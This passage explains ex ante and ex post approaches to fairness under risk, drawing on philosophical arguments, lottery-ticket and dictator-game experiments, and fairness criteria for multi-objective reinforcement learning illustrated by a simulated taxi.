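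One can construct a similar option against any planner who favours equality, however slightly. Only maximising a weighted sum of utilities avoids this problem. He regards this result as much stronger than Harsanyi's theorem because it requires only dominance and a very limited form of the Pareto principle.

The dead are the clearest example of people whose position is certain, and Fleurbaey and colleagues required separability partly so that the dead would not affect decisions about future risks. If a planner who uses the expected equivalent leaves them out, her evaluation depends on when she makes it, because people drop out of it when they die. Fleurbaey is less troubled by counting the dead. Under rank weights, the planner lets people take any risk that is sure to leave them better off than their ancestors, and objects only when bad luck could leave them worse off. He thinks this is close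 to what people mean by sustainability.

### Deciding as if one knew

Ann and Bob might fairly ask why dominance should outweigh their wishes. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) offer an answer in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. The first would leave both with a considerable impairment, a utility of 0.8. The second would give one child perfect sight, a utility of 1, and leave the other with a severe impairment, a utility of 0.65. Each child is equally likely to get either result, so his expected utility from the second medicine is 0.825. If each had a guardian who knew only the odds, both guardians would ask for the second medicine.

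If the guardians knew everything, the winner's guardian would still want the second medicine, but the loser's would want the first. Teresa gives priority to the worse off, so she would side with the loser's guardian. She doesn't know which child would lose, but she knows she would choose the first medicine either way. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve hold that if someone knows what they would rightly choose with full information, whatever that information turned out to be, they should choose it now.

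They support this with two variations. Suppose Teresa knows that the second medicine will cure Adam but not Bill, while the guardians still think the chances are even. She can't justify the choice to Bill by pointing out that his guardian agreed, because the guardian agreed only out of ignorance. The same is true if she doesn't know either but could easily find out. In the original case she can't find out, but the only thing she doesn't know is who will lose, and an impartial person doesn't need to know that.

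Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, makes the same point with the example of a device that has the winner's name written on it. An impartial evaluator who can read the name will judge the result the same way whoever has won, so it shouldn't matter if the name becomes illegible. He argues that a coin is no different, and that before it lands, one person has false hopes and the other has false fears.

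The argument depends on how Teresa would rank the results with full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that she would prefer 0.8 each. If she used square roots, 1 and 0.65 would be worth the same as about 0.816 each, so she would choose the second medicine even with full information. She would refuse it only if she were more averse to inequality. Under the harmonic mean, for example, the unequal result is worth 0.788 each. The loser falls much further in Ann and Bob's gamble, so a planner using square roots would refuse it with full information.

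Full information doesn't help with the shared gamble, because a planner who knew the coin would land heads would accept it and one who knew it would land tails would refuse. The argument also doesn't settle how much a fair chance is worth. If losing a fair draw is less unfair than simply being given less, as Diamond's objection suggests, the planner should compare 5 each with 10 and 1 assigned by a fair draw. With square roots, the fairness of the draw would have to be worth about 0.67 per person to make up the difference.

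### Whose risk is it?

If Ann and Bob are adults, a planner who refuses the gamble looks paternalistic, because she overrides a preference they both hold about a matter that concerns only them. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that it is unclear whether following badly informed preferences promotes people's autonomy. They add that autonomy covers only choices a person has a right to make, and that the medicine belongs to Teresa.

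The first reply seems weak, because people form almost all their preferences about the future without knowing how things will turn out, and they are normally entitled to act on them anyway. The second reply is more convincing, but it works only when the planner controls what is at stake. If Ann and Bob are risking their own 5 units, they are entitled to decide whether to take the gamble.

It also matters whom the planner works for. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties. It judged that the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman, although screening would have prevented some early deaths. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting for her patient shouldn't advise something that is bad for her in expectation. But they argue that public officials also have a duty to the women who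 will end up worst off. Officials could take money from services that bring every woman a modest benefit and spend it on reducing false positives, so that screening no longer did more harm than good in expectation. This might be right even if every woman's prospects were slightly better without the transfer.

Another objection is that people who knowingly take a risk should bear the result. Fleurbaey credits the economists Peter Hammond and Serge-Christophe Kolm with a version of this idea, but argues that it supports the opposite conclusion. Holding people responsible for something normally means ignoring it when we assess how well off they are. Ann is responsible for choosing a gamble with an expected utility of 5.5, but not for how the coin landed. If the planner should ignore anything, it is the 5.5 she expected, not the 1 she got.

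This is a reasonable argument for compensating Ann if she loses, but it is much less clear that it justifies stopping her from playing. He allows for this by distinguishing evaluations from decisions. A gamble may create a regrettable inequality, but preventing people from taking it may be worse.

Insurance raises the same problem. Fleurbaey considers people who don't yet know how healthy they will be, and whose utility is ln(hc), where h is health and c is consumption. Since ln(hc) = ln h + ln c, extra consumption is worth the same to them whether they are sick or healthy, so they have no reason to buy insurance against illness. Those who do fall ill wish they had bought it. A planner who dislikes inequality and knows how many people will be ill would partly compensate those who are, even though nobody wanted to pay for this beforehand.

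Refusing a gamble that everyone wants also has a drawback. Ann and Bob's gamble produces 11 units in total, and the safe option produces only 10. Suppose they face 100 such gambles, each with a fresh toss, and their utilities add up over time. If the planner accepts them all, each person expects 550 instead of 500 and has only about a 14% chance of finishing below 500. With square roots, the expected equivalent of the whole series is about 549. So a planner who refuses every gamble for the sake of its loser turns down a series that is much better by her own standard. She can avoid this by judging people's totals, but then she needs some idea of how many gambles remain.

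Going back to the ex ante rule may not protect unanimity either. In *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, Gustafsson argues that a planner who gives extra weight to people with poor prospects can violate the Pareto principle over a series of choices. The planner who kept tossing a coin for the kidney did something similar. Each patient could expect only 0.1 over eight tosses, compared with 0.45 from a single toss.

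### Prospects under different names

Both sides of this dispute assume that Ann has one set of prospects. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person. The later paper *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* gives the example of a doctor with one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. The receptionist says that Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones is running late, but the doctor doesn't know which of them is Alice. The doctor can give Ms Smith the full dose, which is worth 10 to her and leaves Ms Jones with 0, or split it, which is worth 4 to each.

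Alice and Belinda each expect 5 from "first come, first served", so both seem to do better than they would with half a dose. But the same two women are also Ms Smith, who expects 10, and Ms Jones, who expects 0. Similarly, we could describe Ann and Bob as "the winner", who expects 10 from their gamble, and "the loser", who expects 1.

One response is to count an option as better for everyone if it is better for everyone under at least one way of describing the people involved. Mahtani shows that this turns the Pareto principle into a form of utilitarianism. Suppose Ann is certain to get 10 and Bob is certain to get 1. We can toss another coin, leave it covered, and speak of "the person who is Ann if it landed heads and Bob if it landed tails" and "the person who is Bob if it landed heads and Ann if it landed tails". Each has an expected payoff of 5.5. Descriptions like these make almost any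 option with a higher total count as better for everyone.

Mahtani therefore prefers a strict reading, which requires an option to be better under every set of descriptions that the planner knows picks out each person exactly once. Ann and Bob's gamble no longer counts as a unanimous improvement, because "the loser" would rather have 5. The shared gamble still does, since both people get the same however they are described. So on the strict reading the planner can refuse the first gamble and accept the second without violating the Pareto principle. As in Teresa's case, this depends on the planner already knowing how the loser will fare, though not who the loser is.

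Ann's solo gamble fails the strict test too. The person who is Bob if the coin lands heads and Ann if it lands tails gets Bob's 5 on heads and Ann's 1 on tails, an expectation of 3, whereas the safe option offers 5. The proof that ruled out any preference for equality assumes that the solo gamble is an improvement, so a planner who adopts the strict reading can reject that premise.

Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, objects that the strict reading goes too far. Suppose half a dose would do almost nothing for either patient. Tossing a coin for the full dose then seems right, partly because both patients would prefer it. But if we call whoever loses the toss "Ms Unlucky", she would be slightly better off with half a dose, so the toss no longer counts as an improvement for everyone.

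That is a real loss for anyone who relies on unanimity to defend lotteries, but the planner has other reasons for giving out the full dose. If the full dose is worth 1 to whoever gets it, then using square roots, 1 for one person and 0 for the other is as good as 0.25 for each, so she will split the dose only if half of it is worth more than 0.25. In *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* (2025), Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend the ordinary principle, arguing that the puzzle has a better solution and that welfare economics would lose little even if the puzzle had none.

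### Attempts at a compromise

Like the ex post rule in Diamond's case, the expected equivalent gives the same score to tossing a coin for the 10 and giving it to Ann, in this case 4.33. An ex ante planner prefers the toss to the gift, but she gives the toss and the shared gamble the same score, 5.5. Averaging the ex ante and ex post equivalents gives 4.33 for the gift, 4.92 for the toss and 5.5 for the shared gamble, which is probably how most people would rank them. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a mixture of this kind in 1997.

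Fleurbaey and colleagues object that such mixtures tend to combine the faults of both approaches. The planner scores Ann and Bob's gamble at 4.92, so she refuses it and violates the Pareto principle. If the loser gets 1.3 instead of 1, the score rises to 5.14 and she accepts. But an outcome of 10 and 1.3 is worth only 4.63 each, so she now violates dominance as well. In *Accounting for ex ante fairness in ex post welfare assessment* (2022), Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber try to include fair chances in the assessment of the results themselves.

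People's different attitudes to risk create a further difficulty. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, keep dominance but apply the Pareto principle only to prospects with no inequality in any state. In one version of their method, the planner first replaces each possible result with an equally good one that contains no inequality. She then works out what guaranteed level of well-being each person would accept instead of the resulting gamble, and ranks those levels as she would any other distribution.

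This allows for both cautious and adventurous people, but the planner's overall ranking may not follow expected utility. If she requires it to, adopts a somewhat stronger Pareto condition, and doesn't let attitudes to risk affect how she compares riskless results, then under mild assumptions she must judge those results only by how well off the worst-off person is. A result that gives one person 10 and the other 1 is then only as good as one that gives each of them 1, so she would reject it for any result that gives both the same amount above 1.

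## Dividing twenty lottery tickets: how people's own fairness judgements change

Unlike the planners discussed so far, most people don't use a formula to decide what is fair, and their judgements can depend on when they are asked. Andreoni and colleagues tested this with 702 subjects at the University of California, San Diego, who divided lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya.

Each lottery had 20 tickets, and the family holding the winning ticket received a $10 donation through the charity GiveDirectly. A computer divided ten of the tickets between two families, A and B. The subject couldn't change that division, but she divided the other ten. If the computer had given eight tickets to A and two to B, for example, she could give two to A and eight to B, so that each family held ten.

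The experimenters took care that neither family looked more deserving. Subjects saw photographs of 16 possible recipients of the same type, such as single older women or couples with one child, but didn't learn which two were A and B. Each subject earned $15 for taking part, regardless of how they divided the tickets.

The timing of the choice varied. For an early choice, the subject divided her tickets before the draw. For a late choice, the experimenters first drew the winning ticket and told her whether it was one of the computer's or one of hers. If it was hers, she divided her ten tickets without knowing which had won.

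Andreoni and colleagues call these the ex ante and ex post choices, but the late choice is not fully ex post. By then the subject knows which batch holds the winning ticket but not which family will get the money, so she is still dividing chances.

### From 50% to 75%

Suppose the computer gives all ten of its tickets to A. If the subject gives all ten of hers to B, each family has a 50% chance of winning. She then learns that the winning ticket is one of hers, so B is certain to win under this division. If she may now divide her tickets again and gives five to each family, their chances are equal from that point on.

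Their chances from the start are unequal. A had a 50% chance of winning through the computer's tickets and also gets half of the remaining 50%, which makes ½ + ½ × ½ = 75%, leaving B with 25%. The gap is smaller when the computer divides its tickets less unevenly. If it gives A c tickets and the subject always ends up splitting hers evenly, A's original chance is (c + 5)/20, or 65% when c is 8 and 60% when c is 7.

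She had already planned for this news. When she gave ticket 4 to B, she decided who would get the prize if ticket 4 won, and she did the same for her other nine tickets. Learning that the winner is one of her ten rules out the computer's tickets, but it gives her no new reason to move ticket 4. That is why economists count the second division as a broken plan. It has the same structure as a second toss for Benjamin in Machina's example.

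As with the sweet, an ex ante planner breaks her plan only if she starts afresh after the news. An ex post planner doesn't mind how the tickets are divided, before or after the news. So an even split after the news is "ex post fair" in the experimenters' sense, but the ex post approach gives no reason to choose it.

### What the subjects did

The main experiment had 239 subjects, who each faced eight lotteries. At the end, the experimenters picked one of the eight at random and paid out on it. In the first four lotteries, one group of 71 made only early choices and another group of 72 made only late ones. Two other groups, of 48 each, made two early choices and two late ones, in opposite orders.

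Most early choices gave the families equal totals, counting the computer's tickets. The most common late choice was an even split of the subject's own ten tickets. Equal totals were 34 percentage points less common in the group that started with late choices than in the group that started with early ones, and even splits were 35 points more common. However, a fair number of people still equalised totals after the news, while few split their own tickets evenly before it.

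Earlier lotteries had little effect on choices in later ones. Subjects who had just made two late choices went back to equal totals when they had to choose early in the next lottery.

In the last four lotteries, every subject made early choices. Afterwards, the experimenters unexpectedly told each subject which batch had won in each lottery. Where the winning ticket was one of hers, they showed her the division again and asked her to confirm or change it. Subjects in the group that had so far made only early choices revised 68.3% of the divisions they could reopen, and 78.9% of them revised at least one. Of these revisions, 71.1% were to an even split.

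People often did not settle on a single view even after they had met the problem from both sides. The other three groups had already made late choices, yet they revised 69.4%, 69.8% and 53.1% of theirs. Across all four groups, the most common pattern, in 44.3% of cases, was equal totals followed by an even split. In 17.2%, the subject chose equal totals and kept to them. This second pattern fits the view of Machina's mother, who thinks a chance someone has already had still counts.

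Afterwards the experimenters asked subjects to explain their choices. Almost everyone who had switched from equal totals to an even split said they were trying to equalise the families' chances on both occasions, and nobody mentioned a conflict between the two. One wrote, "I used the same logic as I did before".

### Ten cents for changing the division

These choices would mean little if the subjects didn't care how they divided the tickets. Someone indifferent between every division, like the ex post planner, might choose equal totals at first and an even split later just because both look tidy. But she would give up either division for a slightly larger prize.

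Andreoni and colleagues therefore tied the size of the prize to subjects' choices in three further groups. In the first, after making an early choice, a subject could increase the prize by giving all ten of her tickets to whichever family she had given fewer. Subjects refused an extra ten cents 75% of the time, and even an extra $5 47% of the time. The second group got the same offer after a chance to revise their choice, and refused the ten cents 67% of the time. Subjects in the third group had to accept a smaller prize to keep their revised division, and 56% of the time they gave up ten cents to do so.

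Subjects lost nothing by refusing the extra money, because it would have gone to the families. Their refusals still rule out indifference in most cases, and refusals of an extra $5 show a strong preference. Suppose the computer gave A eight tickets and B two, and the subject evened this out. Each family can then expect $5, and the square roots of these amounts add up to 4.47. Accepting the larger prize of $15 would give A 18 of the 20 tickets, so the families could expect $13.50 and $1.50, and the square roots would add up to 4.90. A planner who maximises this sum would accept the larger prize, so a subject who refused it cared more about equal chances than the planner does.

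Early and late, then, most subjects had a real preference, and it wasn't the same one.

### A broken plan, or one rule used twice

There are two main explanations for the reversals. The first is that people care about consequences, and which consequences seem fair to them depends on when they judge. Before the draw, they want equal chances over the whole lottery. After the news, they want equal chances over what is left, so they undo their own plan. This is time inconsistency, which one would expect from someone who violates the independence axiom and considers only what can still happen.

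The other explanation is that people follow a simple rule about how to act, roughly "where luck has treated people unequally, make them equal". Before the draw, the computer has divided its tickets unequally, so the rule requires people to offset that. After the news, the computer's tickets are worthless and neither family has an advantage, so the rule requires splitting the subject's ten tickets five each. Philosophers call this kind of ethics *deontological*, meaning that it judges an act by whether it follows a rule or duty, not by its results. Someone who follows the rule has not changed her mind, though an economist who looks only at the families' chances will think she has.

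We can't tell these explanations apart from the choices alone, because both predict equal totals and then an even split. But they differ when a person knows in advance that she will get a second choice. If she is inconsistent and knows it, she should want to stop herself from revising, whereas if she follows the rule, she should want to stay free to apply it again.

The experimenters first gave 72 subjects four lotteries in which they could revise their divisions, enough for them to notice their own habits. In four more, each subject could keep the option to revise, give it up, or say that she didn't care. Subjects gave it up 40.6% of the time, kept it 30.2% of the time and didn't care 29.2% of the time. When subjects could give up the option, the revision rate fell from 65.3% to 36.8%, and the share of final divisions with equal totals rose from 37.8% to 49.0%.

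More subjects gave up the option to revise than insisted on keeping it, but this supports the first explanation less than it first appears to, because those who gave it up were mostly not the ones who needed to. Subjects who had never revised in the first four lotteries gave up the option more than 65% of the time. Those who had revised at both opportunities, each time from equal totals to an even split, gave it up only 17% of the time and insisted on keeping it more than half the time. When subjects kept the option, they used it in 85.4% of the cases where they could.

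Andreoni and colleagues suspect that many of those who committed didn't want to enter the same answer twice. That may be right, but another of their results is slightly at odds with it. In a further group of 79 subjects, about 80% kept their preference for commitment or flexibility even though switching would have added 25 cents to the prize. Saving a few clicks seems a weak reason to turn down money for a poor family. Some of the people who committed probably expected to change their answer later and wanted to prevent it, and the authors accept that their data contain some time inconsistency of this kind.

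In the more telling test, another 46 subjects had to plan ahead. They made their early choices, and the experimenters then returned to four of them before revealing anything about the draw. For each, subjects had to say whether they would repeat their division or enter a new one if the winning ticket turned out to be one of theirs. An inconsistent person who has not yet heard any news should repeat the division, because it still equalises the families' chances. But 57% of the planned divisions were even splits, and only 16% kept totals equal. The final figures were similar among subjects in the main experiment who revised after hearing the news, at 53% and 15%.

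People asked for the even split in advance, while the computer's tickets could still win, so the news itself doesn't seem to sway them. This is why Andreoni and colleagues favour the second explanation.

It leaves open whether people would endorse the rule if they understood what it does. Andreoni and colleagues call the rule naive and distinguish two senses of the word. A person may see that her plan gives A a 75% chance and still think it fair, because she cares about treating the families equally each time she acts. Or she may not have worked out the 75%, since that requires imagining a contingency and then multiplying two probabilities, and people often get such problems wrong. Only the first person really has a preference that conflicts with equal chances, because the second has made a mistake in arithmetic.

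The experimenters have some evidence that the reversals are not purely a mistake, because the same kind of reversal appeared in a simpler task with no tickets to count. In that task, the computer proposes one division of the $10, the subject proposes another, and a coin decides which applies. If the computer proposes $8 for A and $2 for B, a subject who wants to equalise expected payments will propose the reverse. If the coin then selects her proposal, she may want to change it to $5 each. Andreoni and colleagues say that the question needs more work.

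The simpler task also helps test another explanation for why people prefer equal chances. People tend to overweight small probabilities, so a subject might divide the tickets evenly because she overvalues each family's chance when it is small, even if she doesn't care about the distribution of expected utility. But such a person would judge each division of the money separately, so she would propose $5 each from the start and have no reason to revise her proposal. The results suggest that the population contains people of both types.

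Fairness judgements that shift in this way could cause problems outside the laboratory. Andreoni and colleagues give the example of health insurance. Beforehand, it seems fair to let everyone buy a policy while they are healthy, at a price that reflects their risk. But some people don't buy one, fall ill, and then face prices they can't afford. It then seems fair to ban insurers from charging the sick more, so a society may reverse its original policy even if everyone agrees at each stage. If people expect the ban, they have less reason to insure while they are well, which leaves insurers with the customers who cost most.

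### When people choose their own risks

Unlike the Kenyan families, who did nothing to bring about their luck, people in the insurance example made a choice, and that seems to matter a great deal to how others judge the result. In the best-known experiment on this, *Just Luck* by Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013), some participants chose how much risk to take. Once the outcomes were known, others, including people with no stake in them, could redistribute the winnings.

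In *Justice under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2013) found that participants mostly accepted inequality between people who had taken a risk and people who had played safe, but eliminated inequality between gamblers who had won and gamblers who had lost. On this view, someone who takes a safe £5 has no claim on a winning gambler's £10, but a gambler who lost does.

The pattern matches neither a pure ex ante nor a pure ex post standard. If fair opportunities were enough, the lucky gambler could keep everything, because both gamblers faced the same odds, and if only results counted, the person who played safe would also share in the pool. The pattern is close to Fleurbaey's position on responsibility, that Ann should answer for choosing a gamble but not for how the coin landed. Participants disagreed, however, and Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, read the same experiment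 as evidence of mixed motives, since many people cared about opportunities and still redistributed afterwards.

In Cettolin and Riedl's own experiment, two people earn a sum of money together by doing equal work, and a third person divides it between them. One of the two receives exactly what the third person allots. The other's share then grows or shrinks by chance, but on average it equals the amount allotted. Neither of them chooses whether to bear this risk, and the third person decides before the outcome is known. Because the third person's pay is fixed, she has no reason to insure herself, whereas behind a veil of ignorance she would.

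Almost all of the deciders split the money equally when neither share was risky, but that agreement disappeared when there was risk. To see why, suppose one recipient's share will either double or vanish on a coin toss. Equal expected payments mean giving each person half the money. But if both people value money at its square root, giving them equal expected utility means giving the person at risk two-thirds, as compensation, whereas maximising the sum of their utilities means giving that person one-third, because money does less good when chance may destroy it.

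A small majority of deciders made choices consistent with some form of ex ante equality, but utilitarian and ex post views also had supporters. On average, the riskier a person's position, the less the deciders gave them. More risk-averse deciders gave more to people in riskier positions, while deciders' beliefs about the recipients' own attitudes to risk seemed to have no influence. People who agree completely about how to divide a known sum fairly can therefore disagree widely about an uncertain one, and what looks like a view about justice may partly reflect the decider's own attitude to risk.

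Luck can also affect people indirectly, through their opportunities. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2022), in *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution*, asked a representative sample of Americans to redistribute workers' earnings. In one version, luck affected the earnings directly. In another, it affected the workers' opportunities, as access to education might, and so changed only their chances of success. People redistributed less in the second version and responded less to differences in how lucky the workers had been. When a worker with better opportunities succeeds, an observer can't tell how much credit the worker deserves. Choices made after the outcome in such an experiment therefore reflect a guess about how much luck contributed, as well as a view about fairness.

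Timing does not always matter either. In *Fair Institutions*, Valasek and Wang had spectators decide whether to equalise workers' earnings before or after the work. Their theory predicted that spectators would equalise less beforehand, when every worker still had a chance to do well, but they found no evidence of this. The reason may be that earnings, unlike the prize in the Kenyan lottery, can be shared, so a spectator who wants equality can secure it at either time. With a single indivisible prize, a spectator can equalise only the chances of winning, which the news then changes.

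### Giving away a chance to win

Impartial judges lose little by being fair. In a *dictator game*, by contrast, one person divides a sum of money with another, who has no say, and loses whatever they give away. Experimenters have adapted the game to test whether people will give away chances as well as money.

Brock and colleagues had 76 people each divide 100 tokens with a stranger in several versions of a game. In the ordinary version the tokens were money, and people gave away 21 on average. In another version they were chances to win a prize of 100, which only one of the two could get. Someone who looks only at results should give nothing in this version, because each token she gives away moves one percentage point of probability from "I win and you don't" to "you win and I don't", and nearly everyone prefers the first result at least slightly. Yet 43% gave some chances away, and the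 average gift was 18 tokens, not significantly less than in the ordinary version.

Concern for chances alone doesn't explain the results either. In two further versions, the giver kept her remaining tokens as certain money, while the recipient got only a chance at a prize. The expected payments were the same as in the ordinary game, so anyone who compared only those would have given the same amount, but people gave less. They may have disliked the thought of a stranger winning more than they had kept. But when the experimenters capped the prize at 50 to prevent this, those who gave anything gave even less. Brock and colleagues mention another possibility, that risk lets givers hide their selfishness, because a recipient who ends up with nothing can't tell whether the giver was mean or the draw was unlucky.

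Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk*, ran a similar comparison. They too found that a substantial fraction of people share chances even when one person's win is the other's loss. But their participants shared less in that case than when the two draws were independent, whereas Brock and colleagues found similar giving in both cases. Both comparisons suggest a mixture of motives, though in different proportions.

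A better estimate needs more choices from each person. Feldman and López Vargas (2023), in *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, collected 178 choices from each of 158 subjects in online sessions run from a university in Lima. In 28 of these choices, the subject set the probabilities of two results, one better for her and one better for her partner, such as 85 for her and 5 for the partner or the reverse. Someone who ranks prospects by expected utility would put all the probability on the result she preferred, unless she was indifferent between them. By the strictest test, at least 53% of subjects consistently split the probability between the two results, and by looser tests up to 70% did.

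The researchers think earlier experiments underestimated how common this is because they offered too few choices. Mostly selfish people give away a chance only when it is worth much more to the partner than to themselves. When the partner stood to gain twice what the subject would lose, subjects on average gave the partner's preferred result a 25% chance.

Feldman and López Vargas also gave their subjects gambles much like the two that Ann and Bob faced. Each subject invested in two assets, one that paid off if a coin landed heads and one that paid off if it landed tails. In half of these tasks, her partner received the same amount she did. In the other half, her partner received what she would have got if the coin had landed the other way. Each person's odds were the same in both kinds of task, so people who cared only about prospects would have invested the same way in both. But subjects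 chose the completely safe option 51% more often when their partner's luck was the opposite of theirs.

This is direct evidence for the concern behind Fleurbaey's expected equivalent, which favours a gamble in which everyone shares the same fate over one in which someone is sure to lose. The same group of people showed both Diamond's preference for spreading chances and Fleurbaey's dislike of unequal results. Feldman and López Vargas estimated how much weight the 118 subjects with consistent enough choices gave to each concern. For the median subject, unequal chances accounted for about a fifth of the concern with inequality and unequal results for the rest. About a third of subjects gave more weight to chances than to results.

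The natural way to model this is to average an ex ante score and an ex post one, much as Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed for planners. Feldman and López Vargas found a flaw in the version that experimenters commonly use. Its ex ante half depends only on average payments and so ignores risk. This version therefore predicts that people who put more weight on that half will take more risks with money, even when both partners win or lose together. In the data, how much people cared about equal chances had no detectable relation to how much risk they took. Feldman and López Vargas's own model treats attitudes to risk and to unequal chances as separate traits. In tasks that involved risk, it was better than the averaging model at predicting choices left out of the estimation.

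None of these subjects could reconsider the chances they had given after hearing how the draw was going. In *Process fairness, outcome fairness, and dynamic consistency*, Trautmann and Van de Kuilen let people with a stake in the outcome reconsider, and a significant share of them stood by a fair process both before and after the uncertainty resolved. Andreoni and colleagues say that reversals in that experiment were only modestly frequent, and that it is not directly comparable with their own lottery. A player with money at stake may revise her choice because a self-serving argument has become convenient, or because her view of the other player has changed.

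### What a learner would make of the tickets

None of these researchers trained a learning system on their subjects' choices, but one can infer what such a system would learn. A system that had seen only early choices would learn to count all 20 tickets and even out the totals. If the computer gave all ten of its tickets to A and someone asked the system to divide the other ten after the news, it would give them all to B. That would leave A with no chance at the prize, and most of the people the system learned from would have overruled it.

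A system that had seen only late choices would learn to split its own tickets evenly and ignore the computer's. If used before the draw, it would give each family five tickets, leaving A with a 75% chance. Few subjects chose that division at that stage. Each system would fit its own training data well, so a developer who tested it only on more choices of the same kind would not notice the problem.

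Pooling the data without recording the timing would be worse. The same lottery would appear in some records with no tickets for A and in others with five. A system that averaged them would give A two or three, which follows from neither rule. A system that fitted the Boltzmann model could attribute the disagreement to carelessness and lower its estimate of β. It would then conclude that people don't much mind how the tickets are divided, even though some subjects cared strongly enough to turn down an extra $5 for the families.

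If the records did include the timing, a system could predict both choices, but it still couldn't tell whether to let someone revise her division. If she is inconsistent and would regret the change, there is a case for holding her to her first division. If she is applying a rule she believes in, holding her to that division would frustrate her at both times. The contingent plans are better evidence on this than any number of extra early or late choices, because people state in them, from the earlier position, what they want done later. But the plans don't show whether a person accepts the 75% or has never worked it out. To learn that, a developer would have to show her the figure and ask again.

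## A learning system that serves two groups: fairness on average or in every run

The subjects in the ticket experiment divided one batch of tickets at a time, but a system that routes deliveries makes thousands of decisions. Its developer has to define fair treatment of customers beforehand. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a logistics company that trains such a system to complete as many deliveries as it can. Deliveries go up, but service to some places gets much worse. The engineers raise the reward for serving those places, and then service elsewhere gets worse.

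*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its *policy*, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, to collect more of them. In the multi-objective version, every action brings a list of rewards. The entries could be speed and energy use, but Fan and colleagues treat each one as a different user's reward. A *run* is one complete attempt at the task, such as a taxi's shift, and the *return*, R, lists what each user or group has gained by the end of it. To compare policies, the developer needs a function that turns this list into a single score, a step called scalarisation. When the entries are people's utilities, the function is a social welfare function, W.

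Chance can make one run differ from the next, so the developer also has to take an average, and can do so at either of two points:

- The *scalarised expected return*, or average criterion, is W(E[R]): average each group's return over the possible runs, then apply W.
- The *expected scalarised return*, or per-run criterion, is E[W(R)]: apply W to the return of each run, then average the scores.

These are the ex ante and ex post approaches under other names, and they agree, as before, when W is a weighted sum.

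### Two lopsided actions and a balanced one

Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) show the difference in *AETDICE* with a system that has three actions. Action A gives 9 to group 1 and 1 to group 2, action B gives 4 to each, and action C gives 1 to group 1 and 9 to group 2. W adds the logarithms of the two returns, which ranks results in the same order as multiplying the returns.

| Policy | Returns | Average criterion | Per-run criterion |
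|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 9 and 1 | log 9 | log 9 |
| Always B | 4 and 4 | log 16 | log 16 |
| A or C on a coin toss | 9 and 1, or 1 and 9 | log 25 | log 9 |

The coin toss gives each group an expected return of 5, so it scores 5 × 5 = 25 on the average criterion. No other mixture scores higher. If the system picks A and C with probability p each and B the rest of the time, each group's expected return is 10p + 4(1 − 2p) = 4 + 2p, which is highest when p is 1/2 and the system never picks B. On the per-run criterion, the toss is no better than A, because one group gets 9 and the other gets 1 in every run.

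A developer who used a weighted sum would never choose B. If the weights add up to 1, B scores 4, while the scores of A and C average 5, so at least one of them scores higher than B.

By choosing B, the developer gives up one unit of expected return for each group. Fan and colleagues think this kind of sacrifice is worthwhile, because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is "unfair in every particular episode". With logs, returns of 9 and 1 are as good as 3 each, so B's 4 each is better. But Diamond's objection still applies, because the per-run criterion ranks tossing a coin no higher than always choosing A.

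Despite its name, the per-run criterion also ignores whether the two groups do well in the same runs. Like the sum of square roots in Ann and Bob's gambles, a sum of logs gives the same score to a coin toss where both groups get 9 or both get 1 as to one where one group gets 9 and the other gets 1, as in the toss between A and C. Fan and colleagues define their objective with the geometric mean, √(R₁R₂), which is the equally distributed equivalent for logs. It averages 5 in the first toss and 3 in the second. Taking its logarithm does not change how single results rank, but it can change how gambles rank. A developer who wants the groups to do equally well within each run should average the geometric mean itself.

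### The taxi

Kim and colleagues then tested the criteria on a simulated taxi, adapted from one that Fan and colleagues had designed. The taxi carries one passenger at a time on a grid and serves two groups whose routes are far apart. A run lasts 50 steps. The taxi earns 60 points for each group 1 delivery and 30 for each group 2 delivery, and loses points for invalid pick-ups and drop-offs. The researchers trained it on records of other policies rather than letting it learn by driving. Each of those policies was built to maximise some weighted sum of the two groups' rewards.

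Over 100 observed runs, the taxi consistently served both groups with the policy for the per-run criterion. With the policy for the average criterion, it served only group 1 in some runs and only group 2 in the others, so service was balanced only across runs. Halfway through one run, the taxi had already served group 1 three times. The per-run policy sent it to group 2, while the average policy kept it with group 1.

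The researchers also propose an objective between the two, the *balanced scalarised return*. It has the form G(E[F(R)]), where F curves each group's return before the averaging and G curves the averages afterwards:

F(x) = (x^α − 1)/α and G(v₁, v₂) = the sum of (vᵢ^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)

When an exponent is zero, a logarithm replaces the fraction. Setting α = 0 puts all the curvature before the averaging, which gives the per-run criterion, while α = 1 puts it all after the averaging, which gives the average criterion.

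In the example with three actions, this compromise in the formula doesn't lead to a compromise in behaviour. The best policy is to always choose B when α is below ½, and to toss a coin between A and C when α is above ½. At exactly ½ the two policies tie, because √4 is the average of √9 and √1.

In the taxi experiment the change was more gradual, with runs that served only one group replacing runs that served both as α rose. At α = 0.45, the taxi that had served group 1 three times chose at random between the groups. The policy trained with α = ½ scored much closer to the average policy than to the per-run policy on both criteria. It scored 0.19 on the per-run criterion, compared with 0.11 for the average policy and 1.20 for the per-run policy. On the average criterion it scored 1.75, compared with 1.80 and 1.13. Yet on the α = ½ objective itself, the per-run policy scored −0.797, almost as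 good as the −0.788 of the policy trained for it. Two policies that treat passengers very differently can therefore get nearly the same score, so a developer who chooses α should look at the runs as well.

### Why one criterion needs a coin and the other a memory

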